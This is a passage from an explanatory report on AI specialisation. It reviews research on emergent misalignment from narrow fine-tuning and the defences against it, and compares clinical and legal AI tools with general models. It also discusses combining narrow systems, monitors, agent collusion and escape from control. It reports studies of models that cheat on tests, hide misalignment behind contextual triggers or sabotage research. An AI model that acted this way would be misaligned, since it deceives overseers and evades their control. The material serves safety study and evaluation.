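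Zhang and colleagues also used financial advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein's own results for advice are discouraging. In models trained on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared on average after they had learned only 39% of the task. Stopping training early never prevented misalignment while still letting the models learn at least 90% of the task. Early stopping preserved truthfulness on TruthfulQA more often, in four of the six cases examined.

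The results for code also warrant some caution. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so a "safe" copy could be slightly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their early-stopped models with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure version, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained version, so early stopping had apparently hidden some of its misalignment without preventing it.

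Companies that fine-tune a closed model through its owner's service often can't save copies of the model during training. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This precaution is easy to take, but they tried only one reduced rate on one closed model.

### Defences during training

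A good defence has to stop harm from spreading while still letting the model learn what the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the four harmful datasets and on harmless tasks.

One was a KL penalty like the one above, except that they calculated it on the training examples themselves. In the earlier version of their study, it reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 93% on average in the larger model. But it also made models learn less from those examples, whether the content was harmful or useful. The share of bad answers to medical questions fell from 64% to 38%. On a harmless task that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% at the harder levels, while the smaller model with the penalty scored 1% or less.

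Two other defences push the model towards bad behaviour during training. Inoculation prompting adds the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant", then removes it when training ends. The instruction can already elicit harmful answers, so training needs to change the model's weights less. Preventive steering does the same with an "evil" signal added inside the network. Both reduced the spread, but they could prevent the model from learning when it trained on rewards instead of example answers.

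Mixing ordinary helpful examples into the training data was the simplest defence. In the earlier version, adding 5% reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 90% on average in the larger model and hardly affected learning. However, it could make answers less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for the examples that would help most, by scoring each one:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

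$L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's error on the example, $\bar{L}_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that stops very low errors from distorting the score. If the aligned model has an error of 1.0 and the others average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so training on it pushes against misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. Training on these made the models less coherent, so the researchers removed them. Training on the remaining examples gave the best overall results of any defence in the study.

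No defence is likely to be permanent. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts selected internal features during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training.

Some defences may also make misalignment harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that after common interventions, a model can still misbehave when the context contains certain triggers. The interventions tested include mixing insecure code with harmless examples and training on harmless examples afterwards. A coding model repaired in these ways could pass a test made of ordinary questions but misbehave when a request resembles the insecure code it was trained on.

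Repairs can also look better than they are because of superficial differences between the good and bad examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a model harmful by training it on bad financial advice, then trained it on good advice. It recovered after about 40 examples and resisted a second round of harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model harmful again. They tested only one model, but anyone who evaluates a repair should check that the good and bad examples have a similar style.

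### Good data with some errors

A hospital that trains a specialist model is more likely to include a few hundred mistakes among thousands of good examples than to deliberately fill its dataset with dangerous advice.

The evidence on such mixtures is fairly reassuring. The OpenAI research that Betley and colleagues cite found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before the effect appeared. For some kinds of bad advice, 25% was enough, which is still far above the error rate of a competently checked dataset. Scattered honest mistakes, unlike the experimental data, also don't consistently favour harm, so the model is probably less likely to learn a general tendency from them.

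Zhang and colleagues found that human-written data can also cause broad misalignment when they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers to the same questions also caused some, so training on correct content does not fully prevent it. The effect of the upvoted answers may be more like the general loss of safety after ordinary fine-tuning than the effect of training on insecure code.

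The developer of a specialised model could accidentally introduce systematic faults, which are more dangerous than scattered ones. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on this kind of cheating, even on harmless tasks, can cause emergent misalignment. A financial assistant trained on the conversations that sold the most products might learn something similar if the salespeople were pushy.

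Some developers also remove refusals on purpose, for example so that a model can help security staff test their own network. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) removed refusals for cybersecurity and, separately, for a broader category of safety requests. In two models of about 7 billion parameters, this sometimes also reduced refusals in unrelated areas such as bias. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training data largely restored refusals there, while the models still refused less in the targeted area.

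A vendor can look for this kind of spread by asking its specialised model ordinary questions from outside the domain, in the format of the training examples. For instance, if a legal model learned from client memos, the vendor could ask it for a memo on how to treat a burn or invest a pension, and compare the result with the base model's.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Good behaviour can also spread between domains. Betley and colleagues describe experiments in which a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced a model's misalignment, even when those examples came from one narrow task in another domain.

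Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to make good behaviour spread from one domain to another in older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on situations like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

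This suggests that a vendor trying to fix a specialised medical model might do better to teach it why a doctor refuses certain requests than to train it on the refusals in a benchmark. This method is not yet dependable. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

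## Specialised and general products compared in medicine, law and coding

A hospital or law firm that buys an AI product usually can't see how its maker trained it, but it can compare the product's answers with a general model's. In June 2026, two studies made this comparison for the same medical product and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two clinical tools against three general models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' clinical questions. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, describes OpenEvidence as a system that looks up curated medical sources before it answers, and cites them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The company behind OpenEvidence reports that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily.

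*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first compared both tools with general models on public tests. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 used newer general models and added 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. Each answer had three raters.

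The table combines the public test scores in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the clinicians' ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File*. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench contains health conversations with physician-written criteria.

| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) | Clinicians' rating (100 queries) |
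|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence was only three questions behind Claude. The clinicians' ratings are more informative, because all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, even though they often differed by a point on a single answer. The clinical tools did about as well as Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above Google's search results.

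The systems also did not differ significantly in how often the clinicians flagged answers as harmful or as containing invented information. This is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe, because such answers were rare and there were only 100 queries. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The clinicians' written comments on low-scoring answers suggest that this only partly explains the problem. They criticised OpenEvidence's answers for disorganised writing 13 times, incomplete content 15 times and missing safety information 12 times. No general model had more than four comments about missing safety information. These counts are only a rough guide, because comments were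 optional and the researchers sorted them into categories afterwards.

### The dispute over the study

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions in training. A reviewer raised this before publication, and the researchers responded by adding the hospital queries, which had never been public. The general models still came out ahead, which is a good answer to the charge of contamination. OpenEvidence's co-founder Daniel Nadler later accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for using the two public tests, but the company still values MedQA scores. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that its Darwin model got 100% on MedQA in September.

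Another objection was that the researchers sent questions to the general models through an API, an interface for programs, but had to type them into the clinical tools' websites by hand. Hidden instructions or length limits on those sites could have affected the answers. The researchers also put the public test questions to the clinical tools between September and November 2025 but to the general models in February 2026, according to the *Peer Review File*. They retested the clinical tools in February, but only on the hospital queries. The clinicians' ratings are therefore the fairest part of the comparison, and the researchers came to treat them as their main evidence.

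Those ratings may still favour fluent writing. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who was not surprised that clinicians preferred general models, because they are more fluent and conversational. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the researchers replied that presentation is part of each product and affects its usefulness. That makes sense for a hospital choosing a product, but it makes the ratings a less pure measure of medical quality.

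OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It asked the journal to retract the paper and apologise. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required. If the allegation is true, the researchers should have told readers about the conflict, but it wouldn't explain why 12 clinicians who didn't know the systems' names all preferred the general models. UpToDate's complaint that nobody can reproduce the sample is stronger, since the researchers published their scoring guide and some example queries but not the full set.

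### A second study with the opposite result

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. They showed physicians in the relevant specialty two answers at a time, without naming the systems, and asked which was better. In all, 149 physicians took part. The main measure was the win difference:

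$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 percentage points. The rest were ties. The table shows each system's average result against the other three when physicians saw only the text of the answers.

| Question to physicians | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
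|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Which is more useful for care? | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Which has more authoritative sources? | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Which is more complete? | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Which is easier to verify? | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

These are preferences, so they don't measure how many answers were wrong. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably contributed to its last place, but OpenEvidence tended to win even when its answer was shorter.

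OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. The sample is a larger worry, because OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% finished the survey. Both physicians with an existing OpenEvidence account and those without one preferred it on accuracy, by 33.8 and 22.6 points respectively.

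In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of product that did best. Doctors may well take different questions to a chatbot than to a medical search tool, and each may be better at the questions it usually gets. This can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and physicians judged OpenEvidence the most accurate on those by 14.1 points, even though it had done badly on HealthBench in the first study.

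Two other differences could account for that reversal. Feng and colleagues tested a June 2026 version of OpenEvidence, about nine months newer than the one in the first study's HealthBench test. They also had physicians compare answers, while the first study had three language models mark each answer against HealthBench's criteria. Language models can be poor substitutes for physicians. When Feng and colleagues had three of them make the same comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and all three often disagreed with the physicians about the lower rankings. But they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, so biased marking is probably not the main reason it lost in the first study.

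### Tests designed to find harm

A test of harmful advice supports the clinical tools. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then counted the cases in which following a system's advice could cause severe harm.

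The rates for individual systems ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Four clinical tools that use retrieval had the lowest rates. As a group, they also did better than four of the best general models and were less affected by changes in how a case was described. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A benchmark that counts only dangerous statements would miss most of these omissions.

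The researchers also tested some clinical products by hand, and wherever they could compare the two methods, the results were worse by hand than through an API. The test dates differed, which may explain some of the gap. Still, this suggests that typing questions into websites may have disadvantaged the clinical tools in the *Nature Medicine* study. However, one of that study's reviewers noted that in an earlier version of NOHARM, the best specialised system only very narrowly beat the best general one.

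A comparison of triage advice had more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts that other researchers had already used to test ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers. OpenEvidence recommended care that was not urgent enough in 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. When the prompts included objective clinical data, OpenEvidence missed no emergencies. Both products recommended unnecessary care in about two-thirds of the cases where the person could safely have stayed at home.

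Both products are for health and they have different users, so the gap between them can't show that specialisation makes a system safer. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test used only one response, while ChatGPT Health is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. The objection is reasonable, but a frightened patient might stop after one response.

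### Legal research tools

Legal research companies have made stronger promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations, or invented information, to nearly zero in the company's Westlaw product. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete.

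| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | About 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Under 25% | About 17% | Over 40% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters most to a lawyer who already has an answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. When it gave a complete answer, it was roughly as unreliable as Westlaw's tool.

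The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general model in the study. Magesh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, but that research used different questions, so comparing those rates directly with the table would exaggerate the benefit of the legal tools. The study is good evidence that retrieval didn't eliminate errors, but all these systems are now old, so it doesn't show whether today's legal products are more reliable than today's general models.

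Its explanation of how retrieval fails is more durable. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit. The search might return a judgment that closely matches the question but comes from another state, or one that a higher court has since overruled. Even if the model summarised that judgment perfectly and gave a working link to it, the advice would be wrong.

Magesh and colleagues found an error of this kind in Lexis+ AI, which applied a standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The Westlaw tool instead attributed an invented statement to the federal bankruptcy rules. Restricting the search to legal documents prevents neither error, because the system must also identify which law is in force and the model must stick to what it has retrieved.

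### Coding products and code models

In coding, specialised and general products often use the same model. Claude Code, for example, runs Anthropic's general Claude models with tools for editing files and running programs. Comparing it with the Claude chatbot would mainly test those tools and the limits on them, which matter a great deal. In the experiment on coding agents' permissions, clearly stating the scope was enough to stop Claude Code from making any changes outside it.

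A dedicated code model such as Qwen2.5-Coder allows a better test of specialised training, because Alibaba also publishes the general Qwen2.5 models it started from. A company could give both models the same requests and count how many of the resulting programs have security flaws. Testing only the code model, as in the CREST experiment, doesn't show what difference the specialised training made.

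Such a test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to write about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

programs. If the code model's rate were 18%, as in the CREST experiment, and the general model's were 14%, that would be about 1,300 programs each. Software can find many kinds of security flaw automatically, so a coding company can afford this. Having three clinicians rate 1,300 medical answers from each system would cost far more, which is one reason the hospital study used only 100 queries.

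The two models should also come from the same family. General models from different companies behaved very differently in Gray Swan's cheating tests, so comparing one company's code model with another's general model might mostly measure how much safety training each company did.

### What the comparisons can show

None of these comparisons includes a system with narrow capabilities, such as a chess engine. The specialised products contain language models that can probably do much more than their makers allow, so they are narrow by fine-tuning, in permitted use, or both. Outsiders often can't tell which, because the makers of the two clinical tools don't disclose their base models or training methods, according to TechTarget.

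This makes it hard to know what to conclude about specialisation from a win or a loss. Suppose a company adds a curated medical search to an older general model, and the scores on a medical test are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Model alone | With medical search |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70 | 84 |
| Newer model | 86 | 93 |

The search added 14 points to the older model's score and would add 7 to the newer one's. A hospital that compares the company's product with the newer model alone will see scores of 84 and 86, and may wrongly conclude that specialisation is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes the same point about fine-tuned medical models. Most of them did no better than several general models, but the models also differed in size and generation, so the result doesn't show that medical training is ineffective.

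The contrast between specialised and general products is also smaller than it sounds, because the general models in both studies of OpenEvidence could search the web. The products differed in whether they searched curated medical sources or the whole web, but also in many other ways.

The comparisons measure the quality of answers much more than how easily somebody can verify a system. A narrow purpose makes verification easier only if the maker lets people test the product, and the clinical tools were hard to test. Researchers at NYU Langone could record the exact dated version of GPT-5.2 they tested, but they had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand, which limited how many they could ask. Feng and colleagues could use OpenEvidence through an API, but it had no version number, so nobody can be sure that a later test uses the same system.

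Better answers may not lead to better care either. In a randomised study within the NOHARM project, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with help from a general model, but they often left out its useful suggestions and scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### What a specialised product can add

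The clearest advantage of a specialised product is that its sources are easier to check. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, which is where the legal tools often failed. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes a feature that rates the medical literature using GRADE, a standard system for judging the strength of evidence. This lets a doctor see whether a recommendation depends on a large trial or a handful of cases.

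Physicians seem to value citations. When Feng and colleagues showed them the citations as well as the text, OpenEvidence led by 59.7 points on ease of verification, compared with 26.2 points for text alone. The citations may have helped some physicians guess which product they were reading, and physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only slightly about which was easier to verify. But the increase is large, and it makes sense that an answer with good references is easier to check.

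A fixed purpose also gives a product's maker a clear basis for deciding what the product should decline. UpToDate's refusals may reflect this, though a refusal helps a doctor only if the product couldn't have answered the question safely. A maker can also take responsibility for mistakes, as the manufacturer of the retinal screening system does by contract, but other specialised products may not come with such a promise.

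Hospitals can get some of these benefits with a general model. For example, NYU Langone's private version of GPT logged clinicians' questions, and the researchers drew their 100 queries from those logs. A hospital could use similar logs to find failures and build tests from its own doctors' questions, whichever model it buys.

Adam Rodman, a doctor and AI researcher in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence, a specialised product, for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. *PsychiatryBench* found a similar split in Google's MedGemma, which did well on classifying disorders and on multiple-choice questions but was less competitive on treatment plans. A drug dose is also easier to verify than a second opinion, because the doctor can open the source and read the number.

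## Whether the advantage survives when narrow systems are combined

Some researchers propose combining many limited AI systems to do the work people expect from a very capable general one. A doctor does this by hand, on a far smaller scale, when looking up a dose in one AI product and asking another for a second opinion. Each system might be easier to check than a general model, but some failures appear only when the systems work together.

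### Proposals built on limited systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a task with limited scope and a definite end, such as translating a document. When a client needs something new, other services interpret the request, ask questions, propose a design, and build and test the result. Together the services could eventually do anything a general AI agent could, but no single system would have to pursue long-term goals or rewrite itself.

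These services have narrow tasks but can have very broad knowledge. A good translation system, for example, needs knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives. Drexler argues that training for efficiency as well as quality would remove everything unrelated to the task, but ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on a model to be efficient.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre worries about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. An auction-bidding bot has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. Aguirre would allow systems with two of these properties under careful control, and would let people combine tools into a system that is general and highly capable only as a whole. If a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what it can do, meaning a stated probability of failure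 and a reason to believe that number. But Aguirre concedes that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to it) to escape human control, so limiting any of the three helps. A narrow agent knows little outside its field, and its makers can restrict its actions, for example to driving a car or running a laboratory robot. A second model, with no goals of its own, would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Their long-term version of this second model, called Scientist AI, is a research plan, but they suggest adapting existing language models in the meantime.

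### Three correct models and one allergy

Suppose a hospital uses three models to treat a patient with an infection and a penicillin allergy. Each model has its own specification, and each design team has made an assumption about the others.

| Model | What it must do | What its designers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Rate the urgency and summarise the complaint correctly | The prescribing model will ask about allergies |
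| Prescribing | Choose a suitable drug that doesn't conflict with the allergy field | A blank field means the triage model asked and found none |
| Scheduling | Book the first injection as early as the urgency requires | Somebody has checked every signed prescription |

The triage model rates the infection correctly but leaves the allergy field blank. The prescribing model detects no conflict and selects penicillin, and the scheduling model books an injection for that afternoon. The patient is allergic to penicillin and has a severe reaction, although all three models met their specifications. Further tests, or even a proof, that each model met its own specification would not have revealed the problem.

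Boaz Barak's 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, notes that complex software needs detailed contracts that each component must satisfy, so that other components can rely on it. Such a contract has the form "if assumption $A$ holds, then guarantee $G$ holds". For the prescribing model, $A$ is that the field lists every allergy the patient knows of, and $G$ is that the drug conflicts with none of them. To show that $G$ holds in the hospital, somebody also has to show that

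$$G_{\text{triage}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{prescribing}}$$

This step fails because the triage model guarantees nothing about allergies. Once the designers write the assumption down, they can see the gap and fix it. They could require the triage model to ask about allergies and to record "none" and "not asked" as separate entries. The prescribing model would then send every "not asked" case back.

A model's guarantees usually hold only most of the time. If three guarantees each fail in at most 1 case in 1,000, some guarantee fails in at most 3 cases in 1,000, whether or not the failures are related. With 100 parts, each with one such guarantee, that limit rises to 1 case in 10. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would require each part to fail in at most 1 case in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes about 300,000 tests of each part without a failure, or 30 million tests in all.

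Testing the whole system directly would take only about 3,000 representative cases without a failure, but the hospital would need a new set whenever it changed any part. With contracts, it could replace the scheduling model and test only the replacement, if the contracts covered everything the other parts rely on. A sensible hospital would use contracts to find gaps early and tests of whole cases to catch assumptions that nobody wrote down.

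### How interactions multiply

A system of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might affect each other. Some failures require three or more parts, and there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible groups of two or more parts.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | About $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

Designers can prevent most of these interactions by limiting which parts exchange information. A chain of 100 parts has only 99 direct connections, though an error early in the chain can still travel to the end. Drexler expects few connections to be necessary, because work divides into loosely related specialities. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have little to do with each other even inside one company. Patient care is harder to divide this way, because an allergy matters to almost everyone who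 treats the patient.

The separate monitor that Bengio and colleagues propose could help, because it would judge the final action instead of one model's share of the work. It would average over the possible explanations $T_i$ of what it observes:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,P(\text{harm} \mid T_i)$$

In an invented example for the blank allergy field, the monitor gives a 94% probability that the patient has no allergy and a 6% probability that the patient is allergic. The injection's chance of causing serious harm is 0.1% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the average risk is about 1.3%. If the hospital's limit were 0.5%, the monitor would block the injection. A monitor that used only the more likely explanation would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

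This monitor has to cover infections, drugs, allergies and appointments. Bengio and colleagues say such a monitor must be at least as capable as the systems it guards. The safety of a collection of narrow medical models might therefore depend on a much broader model, which would also need to be verified.

A combined system also has abilities that each of its parts lacked. Drexler says that "comprehensive" services are effectively as general as artificial general intelligence, and accepts that they could help criminals or build dangerous agents. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, which Drexler thinks needs further study.

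### Collusion

No model in the hospital had the goal of harming the patient, but Bengio and colleagues raise the further possibility that AI agents might cooperate against people's interests. Two agents might do this without being programmed to, if it made each one's goals easier to achieve. Narrowness would then offer less protection, because the agents could combine different skills, such as persuasion and breaking into computers. Copies of the same agent are a particular concern because they are likely to share goals.

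Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering systems. Collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, and can all observe what the others do. Designers can instead use many different systems, give each only the information it needs, and start each one afresh for every problem. If some systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, a single honest critic could expose a misleading answer.

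These positions are closer than they look, because Drexler's argument is about systems that answer separate questions, while Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about agents that pursue goals over time. Collusion is hardly a concern for a simple dose calculator, which has no goals. It would matter more for a hospital's agents if they shared a base model, kept memories and worked from the same records, because these are close to the conditions Drexler wants to avoid.

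The benefit of extra critics also depends on how different they are. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of missing a misleading answer. The chance that all five miss it is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, if their mistakes are independent, but up to 50% if they are near-copies that make the same mistakes. Specialists with a common base model often share its weaknesses, so five medical products might be much less diverse than they appear.

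### Whether people will settle for limited systems

Even if limited systems are safer, people may not choose them. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems which act will beat those that only advise. Most people who ask for directions want to arrive, and would prefer not to drive at all. Human approval also limits speed. If people take up a share $h$ of the time a task needs, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

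$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

When $h$ is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Human approval can eventually reduce quality too. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, the players at first added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions. As the programs improved, the players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

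Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking than systems that only give advice. An agent may choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. It could also choose only to give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, AI labs are trying to build agents because users want them. In programming, agents are already ordinary products.

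But this is mostly an argument against systems that only give advice. An agent can still be narrow, like the airline's customer-service agent, which has only a few reservation tools. Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks, and Bengio and colleagues also consider narrow agents. Many of Gwern's examples, such as choosing what to learn from, are actions during training, so a development service could take them without the finished product being able to.

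Buyers also care about more than capability. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. Aguirre proposes changing the incentives by imposing strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and exempting developers who show that their systems are weak, narrow or passive. Speed also matters less in some fields. A trading firm may lose money while a person reads a recommendation, but a patient waiting for a three-hour infusion loses little if a doctor spends two minutes checking the recommendation.

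The pressure to merge narrow systems may be harder to resist. A general model that handled the patient's whole visit would have no allergy field to misread, although it could still fail to ask about allergies. The hospital would also have fewer contracts to write. In 2019 Drexler expected broad abilities to come mainly from combining specialised components. Single, broadly trained models have done better at language work than his forecast suggested, so a company that keeps its models separate may lose some quality as well as convenience.

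*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement by Drexler that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post considers tools likely components of well-aligned systems, but warns that people could use the same methods to build misaligned agents. It adds that almost all alignment work carries this danger, which is therefore hardly a reason to reject tools.

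### An automated AI researcher

Some people hope to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it work out how to align AI, and only then deploy more general systems. Barak explains that this plan appeals to them because AI research is narrower than the full range of human tasks and gives attackers fewer openings, so an AI that does only research should be easier to make safe.

However, the job is much broader than its title suggests. Barak points out that an automated researcher would need to browse the web, use training data from various sources and install other people's software, all of which give attackers a way in. It is also unclear how narrow the alignment problem is, because governing intelligent systems is partly a social question. The table shows how the whole job and one small part of it, finding the best learning rate for a training run, compare on the four conditions that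 make a narrow system easier to align and verify.

| Condition | Choosing a learning rate | The whole research job |
|---|---|---|
| Few other abilities | The program only changes a number | Programming skill also helps with cyberattacks |
| Clear specification | Lowest error on a fixed test | Find results that are true and important |
| Good test coverage | Rates within a stated range | Questions nobody has studied before |
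| Detectable failures | Repeat the training run | Sabotage can look like an experiment that failed |

Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing a narrow agent's domain so that the agent lacks skills, such as hacking, that could help it escape control. They also warn that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. An automated AI researcher could be assigned to build more capable AI.

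Drexler is more optimistic, because AI research consists of many smaller tasks and its basic results need not affect the outside world directly. Separate services could search for better network designs, tune settings and run tests, while people decide what to look for. This is a good reason to automate those tasks separately, but the whole job is still broad, because some person or system has to choose the questions, interpret surprising results and decide what to try next. A model that takes over those decisions needs most of the breadth that the division into services was meant to avoid. People could keep making the decisions, but that would limit the speed of the research, as Gwern's argument implies.

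Timing is another difficulty, because Barak expects AI abilities to improve unevenly and companies to deploy agents as they go, leaving no pause between the first expert AI researcher and the widespread use of powerful agents. Barak also doesn't expect a single discovery to make AI safe. As with computer security, safety will take several layers of protection, some of which developers have to build in advance. For example, a software flaw is much easier to fix if a system for sending out secure updates already exists. Barak therefore recommends devoting a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and protection, instead of waiting for an automated researcher to solve the problem.
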